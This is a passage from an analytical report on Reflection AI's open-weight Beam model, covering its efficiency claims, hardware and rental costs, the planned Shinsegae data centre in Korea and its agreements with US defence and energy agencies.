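A model can therefore save computing by having fewer active parameters or by writing fewer tokens, and Beam does both. Marshall calculates that each token from Muse Spark Open, which has 42 billion active parameters, takes about 1.8 times as much computing as one from Beam. If Muse Spark Open also needed 20,000 tokens for a task that Beam finished in 10,000, the ratio would double to about 3.7. Those token counts are invented, because Meta hasn't published how many tokens its model uses per task, but they show how an ordinary difference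 in size, combined with using half as many tokens, can produce a figure like Reflection's.

Most of these tokens are reasoning that a model like Beam writes before it answers, and this reasoning can be many times longer than the answer. Reflection shortened it by penalizing unnecessary tokens, so that the shorter of two successful attempts scored higher.

Asked what Beam lost in exchange, Antonoglou said, "You don't give up anything." That is hard to believe for difficult tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the new index at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum, which costs ten times as much, so longer reasoning clearly helps that model a lot. Reflection may have removed only rambling, in which case Antonoglou is right, or it may also have removed some checking that would have caught mistakes. Finding out would require comparing Beam with a version trained without the penalty.

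Artificial Analysis, which had early access to Beam, said on 5 October that it looked likely to be among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). But a buyer wants the cheapest model that does the job, and a model that is efficient for its level of intelligence may not be intelligent enough to do it.

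Reflection's own comparison has two weaknesses. First, its chart of scores against tokens covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and an older, smaller Meta model, but omits DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for efficiency. Antonoglou does say Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Second, token counts depend on settings. SCRP notes that GLM-5.2 defaults to maximum effort, and Muse Spark Open also defaults to its highest setting. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists low, high and maximum effort for GLM-5.3. Almost any concise model would look good against rivals left on their defaults, so a fair test would run each rival at several settings and compare the cost of reaching a given score.

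### What the efficiency claim leaves out

An estimate based only on the tokens a model writes leaves out the tokens it reads, which each take roughly as much arithmetic. In agent work the model often reads far more than it writes. The coding agent from earlier, for example, reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000. If a model of Muse Spark Open's size reads the same 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, it does about 1.9 times as much computing as Beam. That is about half the earlier estimate of 3.7, and nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from Beam's smaller number of active parameters rather than its shorter reasoning.

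Caching can recover part of this loss. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, so a server can store the results of processing that text and reuse them. If 180,000 of the 200,000 tokens are cached, the ratio goes back up to about 2.4.

The same thing happens to a customer's bill. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's price as $1.40 per million tokens read, $0.26 per million read from the cache and $4.40 per million written. At those prices, cutting the written tokens from 20,000 to 10,000 reduces the cost of the coding task by 12% without caching and 27% with it. Beam's conciseness will therefore save buyers very little if their agents read large files and write short answers, but a lot if their agents think for a long time about short questions.

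The estimate also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. In the standard design, this work grows with the length of the text. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, an attention width of 8,000 and as many active parameters as Beam, the usual formula gives 4 × 60 × 8,000 operations per new token for every token already in the context. At about 24,000 tokens of context, attention takes as much arithmetic as all the active parameters, and at 200,000 tokens it takes about eight times as much. With long prompts, the design of the attention step can therefore matter more than the number of active parameters, so developers of long-context models use shortcuts. Z.ai's engineers modified a method from DeepSeek that attends to only some of the earlier tokens, which made it practical to extend GLM's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million.

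Finally, a chip must fetch parameters from its memory before using them, and fetching is often slower than the arithmetic. With a single user, Beam needs only a small share of its parameters for each token. With 20 users at once, different users' tokens go to different experts. If the choices were random, the server would have to fetch about 61% of the parameters at each step, and with 100 users it would fetch nearly all of them. Beam's speed on a busy server therefore depends partly on its 501 billion total parameters. Beam still has an advantage over Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, but the advantage is smaller than the difference in active parameters suggests.

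The claim can still be true, but "three to four times less" applies to writing tokens, so a buyer should expect a smaller saving on most real workloads. The best test is to run the same few hundred tasks through Beam and a rival on the same server and count the correct results each produces in an hour.

### How much hardware does it need?

The memory the weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so 501 billion of them take 1,002 GB. At 8 bits they take 501 GB, and at 4 bits about 251 GB.

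Other models' file sizes are close to what this arithmetic predicts. Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, reports that a Tencent model with 295 billion parameters, plus 3.8 billion in an extra component, takes 598 GB at full precision and 300 GB at 8 bits. The arithmetic gives 598 GB and 299 GB. Versions at around 4 bits tend to be somewhat larger than predicted because developers usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with 304 billion parameters takes 167 GB (Willison, 2026), or about 4.4 bits per parameter. At that rate, Beam would take about 275 GB.

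Companies usually buy Nvidia's AI chips in servers of eight. The older H100 has 80 GB of memory, the H200 has 141 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. The B300 belongs to the same generation as the chips Reflection trained on. The table shows how much memory is left on one server after loading Beam.

| Version of Beam | Size of weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | Eight B300s (2,304 GB) |
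|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,002 GB | Does not fit | 126 GB left | 1,302 GB left |
| 8-bit | 501 GB | 139 GB left | 627 GB left | 1,803 GB left |
| 4-bit | 251 GB | 389 GB left | 877 GB left | 2,053 GB left |

The server uses the leftover memory to store its record of each conversation. The size of that record depends on the model's design. In a fairly typical design, with 60 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token at 8 bits, the record takes about 123 kilobytes per token. An agent with 200,000 tokens of context would need about 25 GB, and one that filled the million-token window would need 123 GB. On that assumption, the eight H200s could serve only one user with a full window if they ran the 16-bit version of the model. With the 8-bit version, they could serve five such users, or 25 agents with 200,000 tokens each.

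For most buyers, the 8-bit version on one recent server looks like the sensible starting point. The 4-bit version would fit on two H200s, or barely on a single B300 with very little memory left to serve users, so it suits a small team or a trial. Older chips such as the H100 can store 4-bit weights but can't calculate with them directly, so they save memory without getting the full speed increase. Customising the model takes more memory than running it, but a firm can rent extra machines for the few days it needs them.

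Beam's size is an advantage here. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits it would need about 1,500 GB, which is more memory than eight H200s have. Muse Spark Open would take 816 GB at 8 bits, which fits on eight H200s but leaves half as much memory for serving users as Beam does. An institution that already owns a server with eight H200s can run Beam comfortably but would have to buy more hardware to run the strongest open model.

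### Should a buyer own the machines or rent the model?

A company that rents a model pays for each task. One that owns a server pays about the same every month however many tasks it runs. Owning becomes cheaper once the number of tasks per month exceeds:

monthly fixed cost ÷ saving per task

The fixed cost varies a lot between buyers, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a server with eight B300s costs $480,000, or $10,000 a month over four years. Power, space and repairs add $5,000 a month, and an engineer to look after the system adds $15,000. The total is $30,000 a month. Doubling that total would double the number of tasks needed to break even.

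For each task, the buyer saves the full price of using a rented model, because the fixed cost already includes electricity. Reflection launched Beam without a price for the hosted version, so the table uses other models' list prices for the same coding task, with 200,000 tokens read, 10,000 written and no caching.

| Rented model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost per task | Tasks a month to break even | Source |
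|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.27 | 3 cents | 977,000 | Willison |
| Muse Spark Open | $1.25 / $4.25 | 29 cents | 103,000 | Marshall |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | 32 cents | 93,000 | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 50 cents | 60,000 | Willison |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2 / $10 | 50 cents | 60,000 | Willison |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4 / $20 | $1.00 | 30,000 | Willison |

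A company with 20,000 tasks a month would pay about $5,900 to rent Muse Spark Open, and owning a server instead would cost it five times as much. A company with 200,000 tasks a month would pay $58,500 in rent and could save nearly half of that by owning a server.

The trading firm from the last section is far from breaking even on a server. If its traders ask 20,000 questions a month, and each uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, renting a model at Muse Spark Open's prices would cost about $585 a month. The firm might still buy a server to keep its notes in the building, but it would be paying $29,400 more a month for that confidentiality.

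These comparisons ignore differences in the models' quality and wordiness. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 on the new index, far above any open model in Beam's class. A company that saves 30 cents a task by using Beam loses money if an employee spends even one more minute correcting the result. Caching also lowers the rent. With 180,000 of the tokens cached, the GLM-5.2 task costs 12 cents and the break-even point rises to about 250,000 tasks a month.

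Beam's efficiency makes it cheaper to run, but it should also make it cheaper to rent, which weakens the purely financial case for owning the machines. If hosting companies priced Beam in proportion to its active parameters, they would charge a little over half of Muse Spark Open's price, or about 16 cents for this task. A buyer would then need to run 187,000 tasks a month to justify its own server.

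### What idle machines cost

Whether the server is worth its price depends on how many hours it runs. Suppose it can finish 400 of these coding tasks an hour, or about 23,000 tokens a second, most of them input. Running day and night, it would finish 292,000 tasks a month at about 10 cents each. If staff use it only eight hours a day for 21 days, it would finish at most 67,200 tasks at about 45 cents each, which is more than the 29 cents per task it costs to rent Muse Spark Open.

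To match that rent, the server has to be fully busy about 35% of the time, or more than eight hours a day, including weekends. Few office systems manage this, because demand peaks in the morning and falls to almost nothing at night. A company can raise its usage by running work that isn't urgent overnight, such as checking old code or summarising archives. A hosting company can keep its servers busy more easily because its customers are busy at different hours, which is a large part of why rented tokens are so cheap.

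Relying on one server is also a risk, because everything stops when it breaks. Buying a second would add about $15,000 a month and raise the break-even point against Muse Spark Open to about 154,000 tasks. On these assumptions, owning servers never becomes cheaper than renting DeepSeek V4 Flash, since even a server in constant use costs three times as much per task. A buyer that is free to rent DeepSeek therefore needs a reason other than cost to run Beam on its own servers.

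A middle course is for the company to rent a server and run its own copy of Beam on it. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $40 an hour. Running them only during working hours would cost about $6,700 a month plus the engineer, or 32 cents a task. That is close to the price of renting Muse Spark Open, and the company still controls its copy of Beam. However, it depends on a cloud company having chips free every morning.

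Customising Beam can rule out the cheapest way to run it, which is to share a host's copy of the original model with other customers. With suitable software, customers can still share that copy if each adds only a small low-rank correction. But a customer that retrains all of Beam's weights has a model nobody else uses, so it needs dedicated machines and pays for their idle hours whether it owns or rents them. A firm that expects light use should therefore try low-rank corrections first, and retrain the whole model only if the improvement on its own tests is worth thousands of dollars a month.

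## What have Reflection and Shinsegae agreed, and what has been built?

Shinsegae Group, which runs the Korean supermarket chain E-mart, wants to become a hosting company and use Reflection's models as one of the main ways to attract customers. So far the two companies have signed a memorandum and made plans. In September 2026 they were still choosing a site, and no report since then describes any construction.

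### What did they sign?

Chung Yong-jin, Shinsegae's chairman, and Laskin signed the memorandum in San Francisco on 16 March 2026. They signed it at the National AI Center, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23%*. The US Commerce Department had opened the center that day to promote exports of American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attended and promised to support the project actively. The Asia Business Daily reports that Laskin visited Chung in Florida to propose working together around December 2025, when Chung went to a Christmas dinner hosted by Vice President JD Vance.

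The partners plan to build the site in phases, up to a final size of 250 megawatts. Reflection is to provide chips, models and engineering, while Shinsegae is to provide the land, building, power, permits and financing. This leaves open who will own the chips, which are probably the most expensive part of the project. Reflection has arranged for Nvidia to supply them, but if Shinsegae raises the money, it carries most of the risk that the chips lose their value before earning back their cost. The planned joint venture would have to settle who owns them and who bears that risk.

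Reflection also plans models adapted to Korean language and culture, according to DigitalToday's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It could post-train Beam on Korean text or train a new model with more Korean from the start. A model designed mainly for English often splits Korean into more tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Training a new model would cost far more, but it could fix this problem, which post-training mostly can't. Reflection has not said which it will do, or when.

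### Why does a retailer want a data centre?

E-mart's revenue fell slightly in 2025 to 28.97 trillion won, and its operating profit was 322.5 billion won, according to BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* (2026). Its operating margin was therefore only 1.1%. A Financial News editorial, *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae* (2026), attributes the project to Shinsegae's view that its existing business has reached the limits of its growth.

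Chung has another reason to look for new income. The group is close to splitting in two, and Chung's half includes E-mart. In the first three quarters of 2026, E-mart had four times the sales of Shinsegae, the department-store company, but only a third of the operating profit (선, 2026, *계열분리 앞둔 정용진 회장···AI·호텔·할리우드 담고 '탈유통' 승부*). Chung is therefore also investing in hotels and Hollywood entertainment.

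The data centre would rent computing power and customised AI systems to Korean companies and public agencies. Shinsegae has a little experience of this business, since its IT subsidiary, Shinsegae I&C, launched a private cloud service in February 2026. Investors liked the plan, and the subsidiary's shares rose by the daily limit on 17 March and were up almost another 24% the next morning, although the memorandum had not committed anyone to buy anything from the subsidiary.

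Some of the most likely customers compete with Shinsegae. Lotte, its main retail rival, is adopting AI across all its companies but would probably hesitate to put its sales data on Shinsegae's machines. Banks, manufacturers and ministries do not have this concern, but they can also use Naver or the American cloud companies.

### What would Reflection do for E-mart?

The second part of the plan covers Shinsegae's own shops, in the six areas the companies named on 17 April, from sourcing products to managing customers. E-mart is to go first because it handles the most products and serves the most customers in the group. According to DigitalToday, E-mart staff were due to start discussing how to carry out the plan when Laskin's team visited Korea at the end of April.

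E-mart's margin is so thin that if AI cut costs by half a percent of revenue, operating profit would rise by about 145 billion won, or 45%. But a language model is not the obvious tool for much of this work. Retailers have had statistical programs for decades for predicting, say, how many strawberries a store will sell on Saturday. A model like Beam could help with tasks related to the forecast. For example, it could read a supplier's email about a frost, get a new estimate from the forecasting program, and draft a smaller order for a buyer to approve.

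Shinsegae already uses AI in its shops. *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI 승부수* (구, 2026) describes a chatbot that quickly settles at least half of the complaints customers send through the digital help service at E-mart and its warehouse chain, Traders. Self-checkouts detect items that customers failed to scan, and staff in logistics, finance and product development use AI agents for routine work. The article treats the work with Reflection as a separate plan that the companies are still pursuing, so none of these uses tests Reflection's product.

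Shinsegae suspended talks with OpenAI to concentrate on Reflection. Earlier in April, Shinsegae and OpenAI had announced their own memorandum, for a ChatGPT-based service that would let customers search for any E-mart product, pay for it and have it delivered. A Shinsegae official told The Asia Business Daily that the two partnerships might overlap and that the group had decided to focus on one. Shinsegae took a considerable risk, since ChatGPT was a finished product and Reflection wouldn't release a model for another six months. Shinsegae set the OpenAI memorandum aside within weeks, which also shows how easily it can leave such an agreement.

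In November, Shinsegae was still describing its retail plans as intentions. "We intend to apply AI to E-mart," a group official said in *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026).

### How big is 250 megawatts?

Some of a data centre's power goes to cooling, and some is lost in converting the supply. Suppose the site draws 250 megawatts in total and uses 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. The equipment then gets 200 megawatts. If storage and networking take a tenth of that, 180 megawatts remain for the racks, the tall cabinets in which Nvidia sells its largest systems.

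A rack of 72 GB300 chips, the kind on which Reflection trained Beam, draws roughly 140 kilowatts. On these assumptions:

180,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per rack ≈ 1,290 racks, or about 93,000 chips

The result depends on how much of its power supply the site can use and which chips it uses. BizHanKook describes a data centre in Yongin that can draw 100 megawatts but has only 64 megawatts of computing equipment, partly because operators keep some capacity in reserve. The Shinsegae site may open with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, which need more power (assumed to be 200 kilowatts each in the table).

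| Case | Power for racks | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks, 80% of supply reaches the equipment | 180 MW | 1,290 | 93,000 |
| GB300 racks, 64% reaches it, as in Yongin | 144 MW | 1,030 | 74,000 |
| Vera Rubin racks, 80% reaches it | 180 MW | 900 | 65,000 |

In the first case, the site would have nearly nine times as many chips as Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning. The number of chips would also equal more than a third of the 260,000 Nvidia chips that Korea's government and four of its largest companies plan to deploy, according to Martin in *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*.

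E-mart could use only a small fraction of this capacity. If a server with eight such chips can finish 292,000 coding tasks a month, as assumed earlier, E-mart would need about 100 servers to run a million tasks of that size every day, which is less than 1% of the site. The whole site could finish about 3.4 billion a month, or 65 for every person in South Korea. Shinsegae would therefore depend almost entirely on outside customers, or on renting the machines to developers for training, which uses up computing power much faster.

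At full power, the site would use 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If electricity costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about 394 billion won, more than E-mart's operating profit in 2025.

Shinsegae called the project larger than any AI data centre built or planned in Korea. That was doubtful even in March, since BizHanKook points out that Naver planned to expand its Sejong data centre to 270 megawatts, though not all of that was for AI. The project is large compared with centres that are already open. *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that a 30-megawatt centre opened in June. A first phase of that size at Shinsegae's site would hold about 11,000 GB300 chips, enough to serve Beam to many Korean companies.

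### Was it the first project of the American AI Exports Program?

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which one group of companies offers everything from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. The Korea Times and the Asia Business Daily both called the Shinsegae deal the first under the program. BizHanKook attributes that description to Shinsegae.

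The program's dates make the claim hard to accept in any formal sense. The department had not yet invited proposals when the companies signed. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), released that day, said it would do so soon. That announcement doesn't mention Reflection or Shinsegae, and the companies' joint press release doesn't mention the program. Applications opened on 1 April and closed on 30 June, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The department received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

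It named the first 33 packages on 16 November, eight months after the ceremony in San Francisco. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI (“Super Intelligence”) Exports Program. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats offer the listed packages to foreign governments, and the packages get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing.

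So in March there was no approved package for Shinsegae to buy. Calling the deal the "first" is fair only in the looser sense that the Commerce Department publicly backed it as an example of what the program was for. If Reflection belongs to one of the 33 groups, the Korean project could now benefit. If it doesn't, the partners could use the second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November and accepts single deals that don't cover the full stack. The second phase suits a project with one site and one buyer better than the first did.

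Federal financing could matter a lot to a partner that has to raise billions of dollars. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the program as economic statecraft, not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. Laskin and Chung were discussing the Shinsegae project months before anyone could apply to the program, so the project is open to that objection.

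### Why does Washington care?

American officials see such projects as part of a contest with China. David Fogel of the Commerce Department called it "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). If a Korean company builds its software around Qwen or DeepSeek, it may later find it easiest to buy Chinese cloud services and chips too. Laskin compared open models to Trojan horses because of this risk, and told the Wall Street Journal that Reflection wants to stop other countries becoming dependent on Chinese infrastructure.

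The project may do less to displace Chinese models than that suggests. A tenant of an Nvidia data centre can download Qwen and run it there unless the operator forbids it. Korean companies that choose models on quality and price would have good reason to do so, because the best Chinese open models are stronger than Beam. The site would more reliably keep Korea buying American chips, which it was already doing in large numbers.

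Reflection has also become useful to American diplomacy. In September, Chung and Laskin appeared together at a Washington event of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for AI and other strategic technologies. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called their project an important milestone in cooperation between the US and South Korea, according to *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* (Lee Kyung-min, 2026).

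### Would the system be sovereign?

Shinsegae argues that customers can alter an open-weight model for their own purposes and manage their information independently, so Korea would not have to send sensitive data abroad. Laskin says Korea will be able to "control, audit and evolve" the system on its own terms. Much of this is right, because once a ministry has a copy of Beam, Reflection can't take it back, and Korean engineers can retrain it without anyone's permission.

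"Audit" is a stronger claim, since engineers would also need the training data to check everything that went into the model. Control of the site is also in doubt. A Korean agency's data would stay in Korea, but Reflection, an American company, would operate the machines holding it, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad. The joint venture could reduce that risk by having Korean staff run the site day to day and letting customers hold their own encryption keys.

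American rules would also affect whom the site could serve. In November 2026 the US government restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. Korea isn't among the five countries that face a new licence requirement for advanced chips, but a Korean operator that wanted to rent a lot of computing power to a Chinese company would still have to consider US rules as well as Korean ones.

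Korea's government has set a much stricter standard for models in its own programme. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build Korean foundation models with public support, including computing power. It expected them to train the models themselves rather than adapt foreign ones. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team, which had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Beam would fall far short of that standard, no matter how much Korean data Shinsegae added.

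The strict standard also has drawbacks. Korean teams have to spend money and chips reproducing abilities that anyone can download for free, and the result may still be weaker. Naver itself has since taken the other approach, announcing in July that it was basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra and adding its own data and training (Naver, 2026). Naver's data centre will use Nvidia chips, so the American export rules also apply there.

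Naver's version looks more sovereign than Shinsegae's, mainly because a Korean company would run the machines and do the training. Shinsegae could narrow the gap if its engineers learned to customise and operate the system without Reflection. The memorandum gives that work to Reflection, so whether Shinsegae's engineers learn it would depend on the terms of the joint venture.

The strict standard is probably more than most buyers need. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in Korea gains little from knowing that Koreans trained the model from scratch. A defence ministry might care a great deal, because it has to worry that someone deliberately trained the model to behave in ways that tests might not find.

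### What exists today?

Olson called the Korean project a first test of the AI factory, but the retail project and the data centre are both still plans, so there is no working system to judge.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Signed on 16 March | Reflection AI |
| Joint venture | In preparation in September; due by the end of 2026; no report that it exists | Lee Kyung-min, The Korea Times |
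| Site | Under selection in September; none announced | Lee Kyung-min |
| Financing | Shinsegae's responsibility; no lender or investor named | Reflection AI |
| Permits | Talks with agencies and local governments to follow the joint venture | DigitalToday |
| Grid connection | No public evidence | – |
| Chips | Nvidia named as supplier; no public order with a quantity or date | DigitalToday |
| Construction | No public evidence | – |
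| Opening date | None announced | – |
| Korean-language models | Planned | DigitalToday |
| AI in E-mart's shops | Six areas named; no report of a Reflection system in use | The Asia Business Daily, No |

Many of these steps are missing because they depend on earlier ones. The partners can't apply for a grid connection or a building permit until they have a site. DigitalToday reported in March that Shinsegae would consult the authorities closely after setting up the joint venture. If that is still the order, the partners would meet their only public deadline by forming the joint venture by the end of December, but most of the difficult work would remain. In its March editorial, the Financial News urged the government to ease its rules on power supply, siting and the environment for large AI data centres.

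Naver's project is further along than Shinsegae's, with a working data centre on its site and named funders. Nvidia says the AI factory there should grow from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028. Brookfield is to provide up to $9 billion of the $10 billion cost, Nvidia $1 billion and Naver the rest. Shinsegae had not settled on a site by September, so having all 250 megawatts running by 2028 would be an achievement.

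At Naver's price of $10 billion for 200 megawatts, Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would cost $12.5 billion, or about 18 trillion won, which is 57 times E-mart's operating profit in 2025. In *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, 김 (2026) puts Chung's bets on AI, entertainment and hotels at a total of 12 trillion won and questions whether E-mart can support them. In the same month, 선 reported that the group was seeking 1 trillion won in outside funding towards 1.4 trillion won of investment. Even if all 1.4 trillion went to the data centre, it would pay for only about 19 megawatts at Naver's price.

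Shinsegae would therefore need a partner like Brookfield, or a much smaller first phase. A lender would want customers who had promised to rent the machines, and the partners have named none besides Shinsegae's own shops. Borrowing might be easier if Nvidia invested, as it did in Naver's project, or if the US government helped with the financing.

On 4 December, Shinsegae was still pursuing a data centre in Korea while investing in promising technology companies abroad, according to 이데일리's *신세계, '아마존 창업자' 베이조스 AI 기업에 투자…신사업 속도* (2026). Shinsegae's latest investment was a stake in an AI company founded by Jeff Bezos.

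## What do Reflection's deals with US government agencies commit each side to?

As far as public documents show, neither agency has promised to buy anything from Reflection. The Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced an agreement but has not published its text. Both deals date from May 2026, five months before Reflection unveiled Beam, so neither department had a released model to test at the time.

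### The Department of War

On 1 May, the War Department announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department wants AI to help its staff combine data, understand what is happening and make decisions in combat, intelligence and office work. An analyst might use a model to combine fifty field reports into one account of a convoy's route. Beam could attempt that, but it handles only text, so it couldn't check the account against satellite photographs.

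The department rates computing environments by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive their data is. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data. The May agreements cover IL6, for secret data, and IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

The announcement commits the companies only to providing the resources to deploy their AI at both levels. It does not commit the department to paying for anything, and it gives no price, duration or start date.

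FutureSearch has described all of Reflection's main deals as memoranda without a price. No price is public, although one may exist. It is harder to confirm that the department's deals are memoranda, because the department calls them "agreements" and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. The article doesn't report which group included Reflection.

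Members of Congress have also had trouble finding out the terms. In a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026). She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection when the company had released no model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. She did not allege that anyone had. OpenAI has published some of the wording of its agreement with the department, including a ban on deliberately monitoring people in the US, but no comparable text is public for Reflection.

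Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, explained in general terms why it signed so many companies. He said that relying on a single supplier was irresponsible and that the department wanted open models, a new effort there, as well as closed ones. According to TechSpot, Nvidia and Reflection are the open-model companies on the list, and Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models. So the department already had one American open model to use while it waited for Reflection's.

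Nemotron gained another way into government in June, when the data company Palantir, whose Maven system already runs on the military's classified networks, introduced software that lets agencies run and control Nemotron themselves (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Reflection wants to sell agencies something similar.

### The Department of Energy

The Genesis Mission is a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to try to make American researchers and engineers twice as productive within ten years. The Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from fusion research to maintaining nuclear weapons.

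Reflection announced on 22 May that it had signed a memorandum of understanding to provide the "foundational AI layer" for all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Hansen, a reporter for the government-technology site MeriTalk, writes that the company's platform should support work on the Genesis Mission's 26 research challenges, including fusion, biotechnology and the analysis of nuclear data. Reflection provides models that the department can customise, and the department provides the computers. For instance, a fusion laboratory might post-train a model on decades of its own experimental logs and use it to suggest settings for the next run.

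Laskin told Axios that Reflection's model was "the open model base of the Genesis mission", but the U.S. Department of Energy's actions suggest a much less exclusive arrangement. By December 2025, it had signed memoranda with 24 other organisations and said that anything they produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. By early June 2026, its website listed 66 partners, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Reflection was not among them, though the department may not have updated the page since Reflection's announcement two weeks earlier.

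On 7 August, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme to produce open-weight models for science. Its first industry partner is Arcee, a small American developer, which is building a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the laboratories. This looks a lot like the job Laskin had described for Reflection. Reflection can still take part, because the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) is accepting more partners and has asked organisations to contribute open-weight models. It wants the models to have "transparent provenance", so it would probably ask Reflection what Beam was trained on.

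Memoranda under the mission don't normally bring companies money by themselves. ExecutiveGov describes Oracle's agreement with the department as non-binding. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies in the mission's consortium had committed more than $800 million in support for the mission. A laboratory could later pay Reflection to customise a model, but that would need a separate contract, and none is public.

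| | Department of War | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 May 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
| Legal form | "Agreement"; unclear whether Reflection has a contract | Memorandum of understanding |
| Reflection provides | Resources to deploy its AI at IL6 and IL7 | Models that the laboratories can customise |
| Department provides | Nothing stated | Computing power |
| Price | None published | None published |
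| Duration | None published | None published |
| Exclusive? | No, one of eight companies | No, one of many partners |
| Beam in use? | No public report | No public report |
| Source | War Department, Breaking Defense | Hansen, Axios |

### Has either department started using Beam?

Since Beam's release in October, neither department has publicly announced an order for it, an authorisation to use it or a system built on it. This is weak evidence that the War Department has none of these, because work on classified networks is often secret. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the national laboratories, which publicise much of their unclassified research.

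Seven weeks is also a short time by the War Department's standards. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work. Staff could first use it on 31 August, 203 days later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this version was cleared only for IL5. If Beam took equally long from the release of its weights, it would arrive in early May 2027.

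The department can move faster when it has to, as it did after its dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, when it had to replace that company's models throughout its classified systems. By September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as the models Maven's users had tried. Beam wasn't out yet, so it was hardly an option. But because the department has just installed two stronger models, it has less need to hurry to add Beam.

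Beam's licence also lets both departments use it without an agreement with Reflection. Any laboratory or military unit can download the weights free and install them, subject to its own security rules. Through the agreements, Reflection can offer help with customising the model, technical support, and perhaps early access to unreleased models. It would have to compete for that business with Palantir and other existing government contractors, all of which can now use Beam too.

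### Why do open weights suit classified networks?

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so an agency can't send questions to a model on a company's public servers and has to run the model where its data is kept. The maker of a closed model can allow this by installing the model's weights in a government facility or a cloud data centre cleared for classified data. This works well enough for Maven to use ChatGPT and Grok, so an agency doesn't strictly need an open model.

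An agency needs less from a model's maker when the weights are open, because its own staff can bring in a copy, keep the same version for years and train it on secret material that the maker never sees. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives much the same reasons for wanting open models in its laboratories. A fixed version is especially useful in science because researchers repeating an analysis from three years earlier need the model that produced it.

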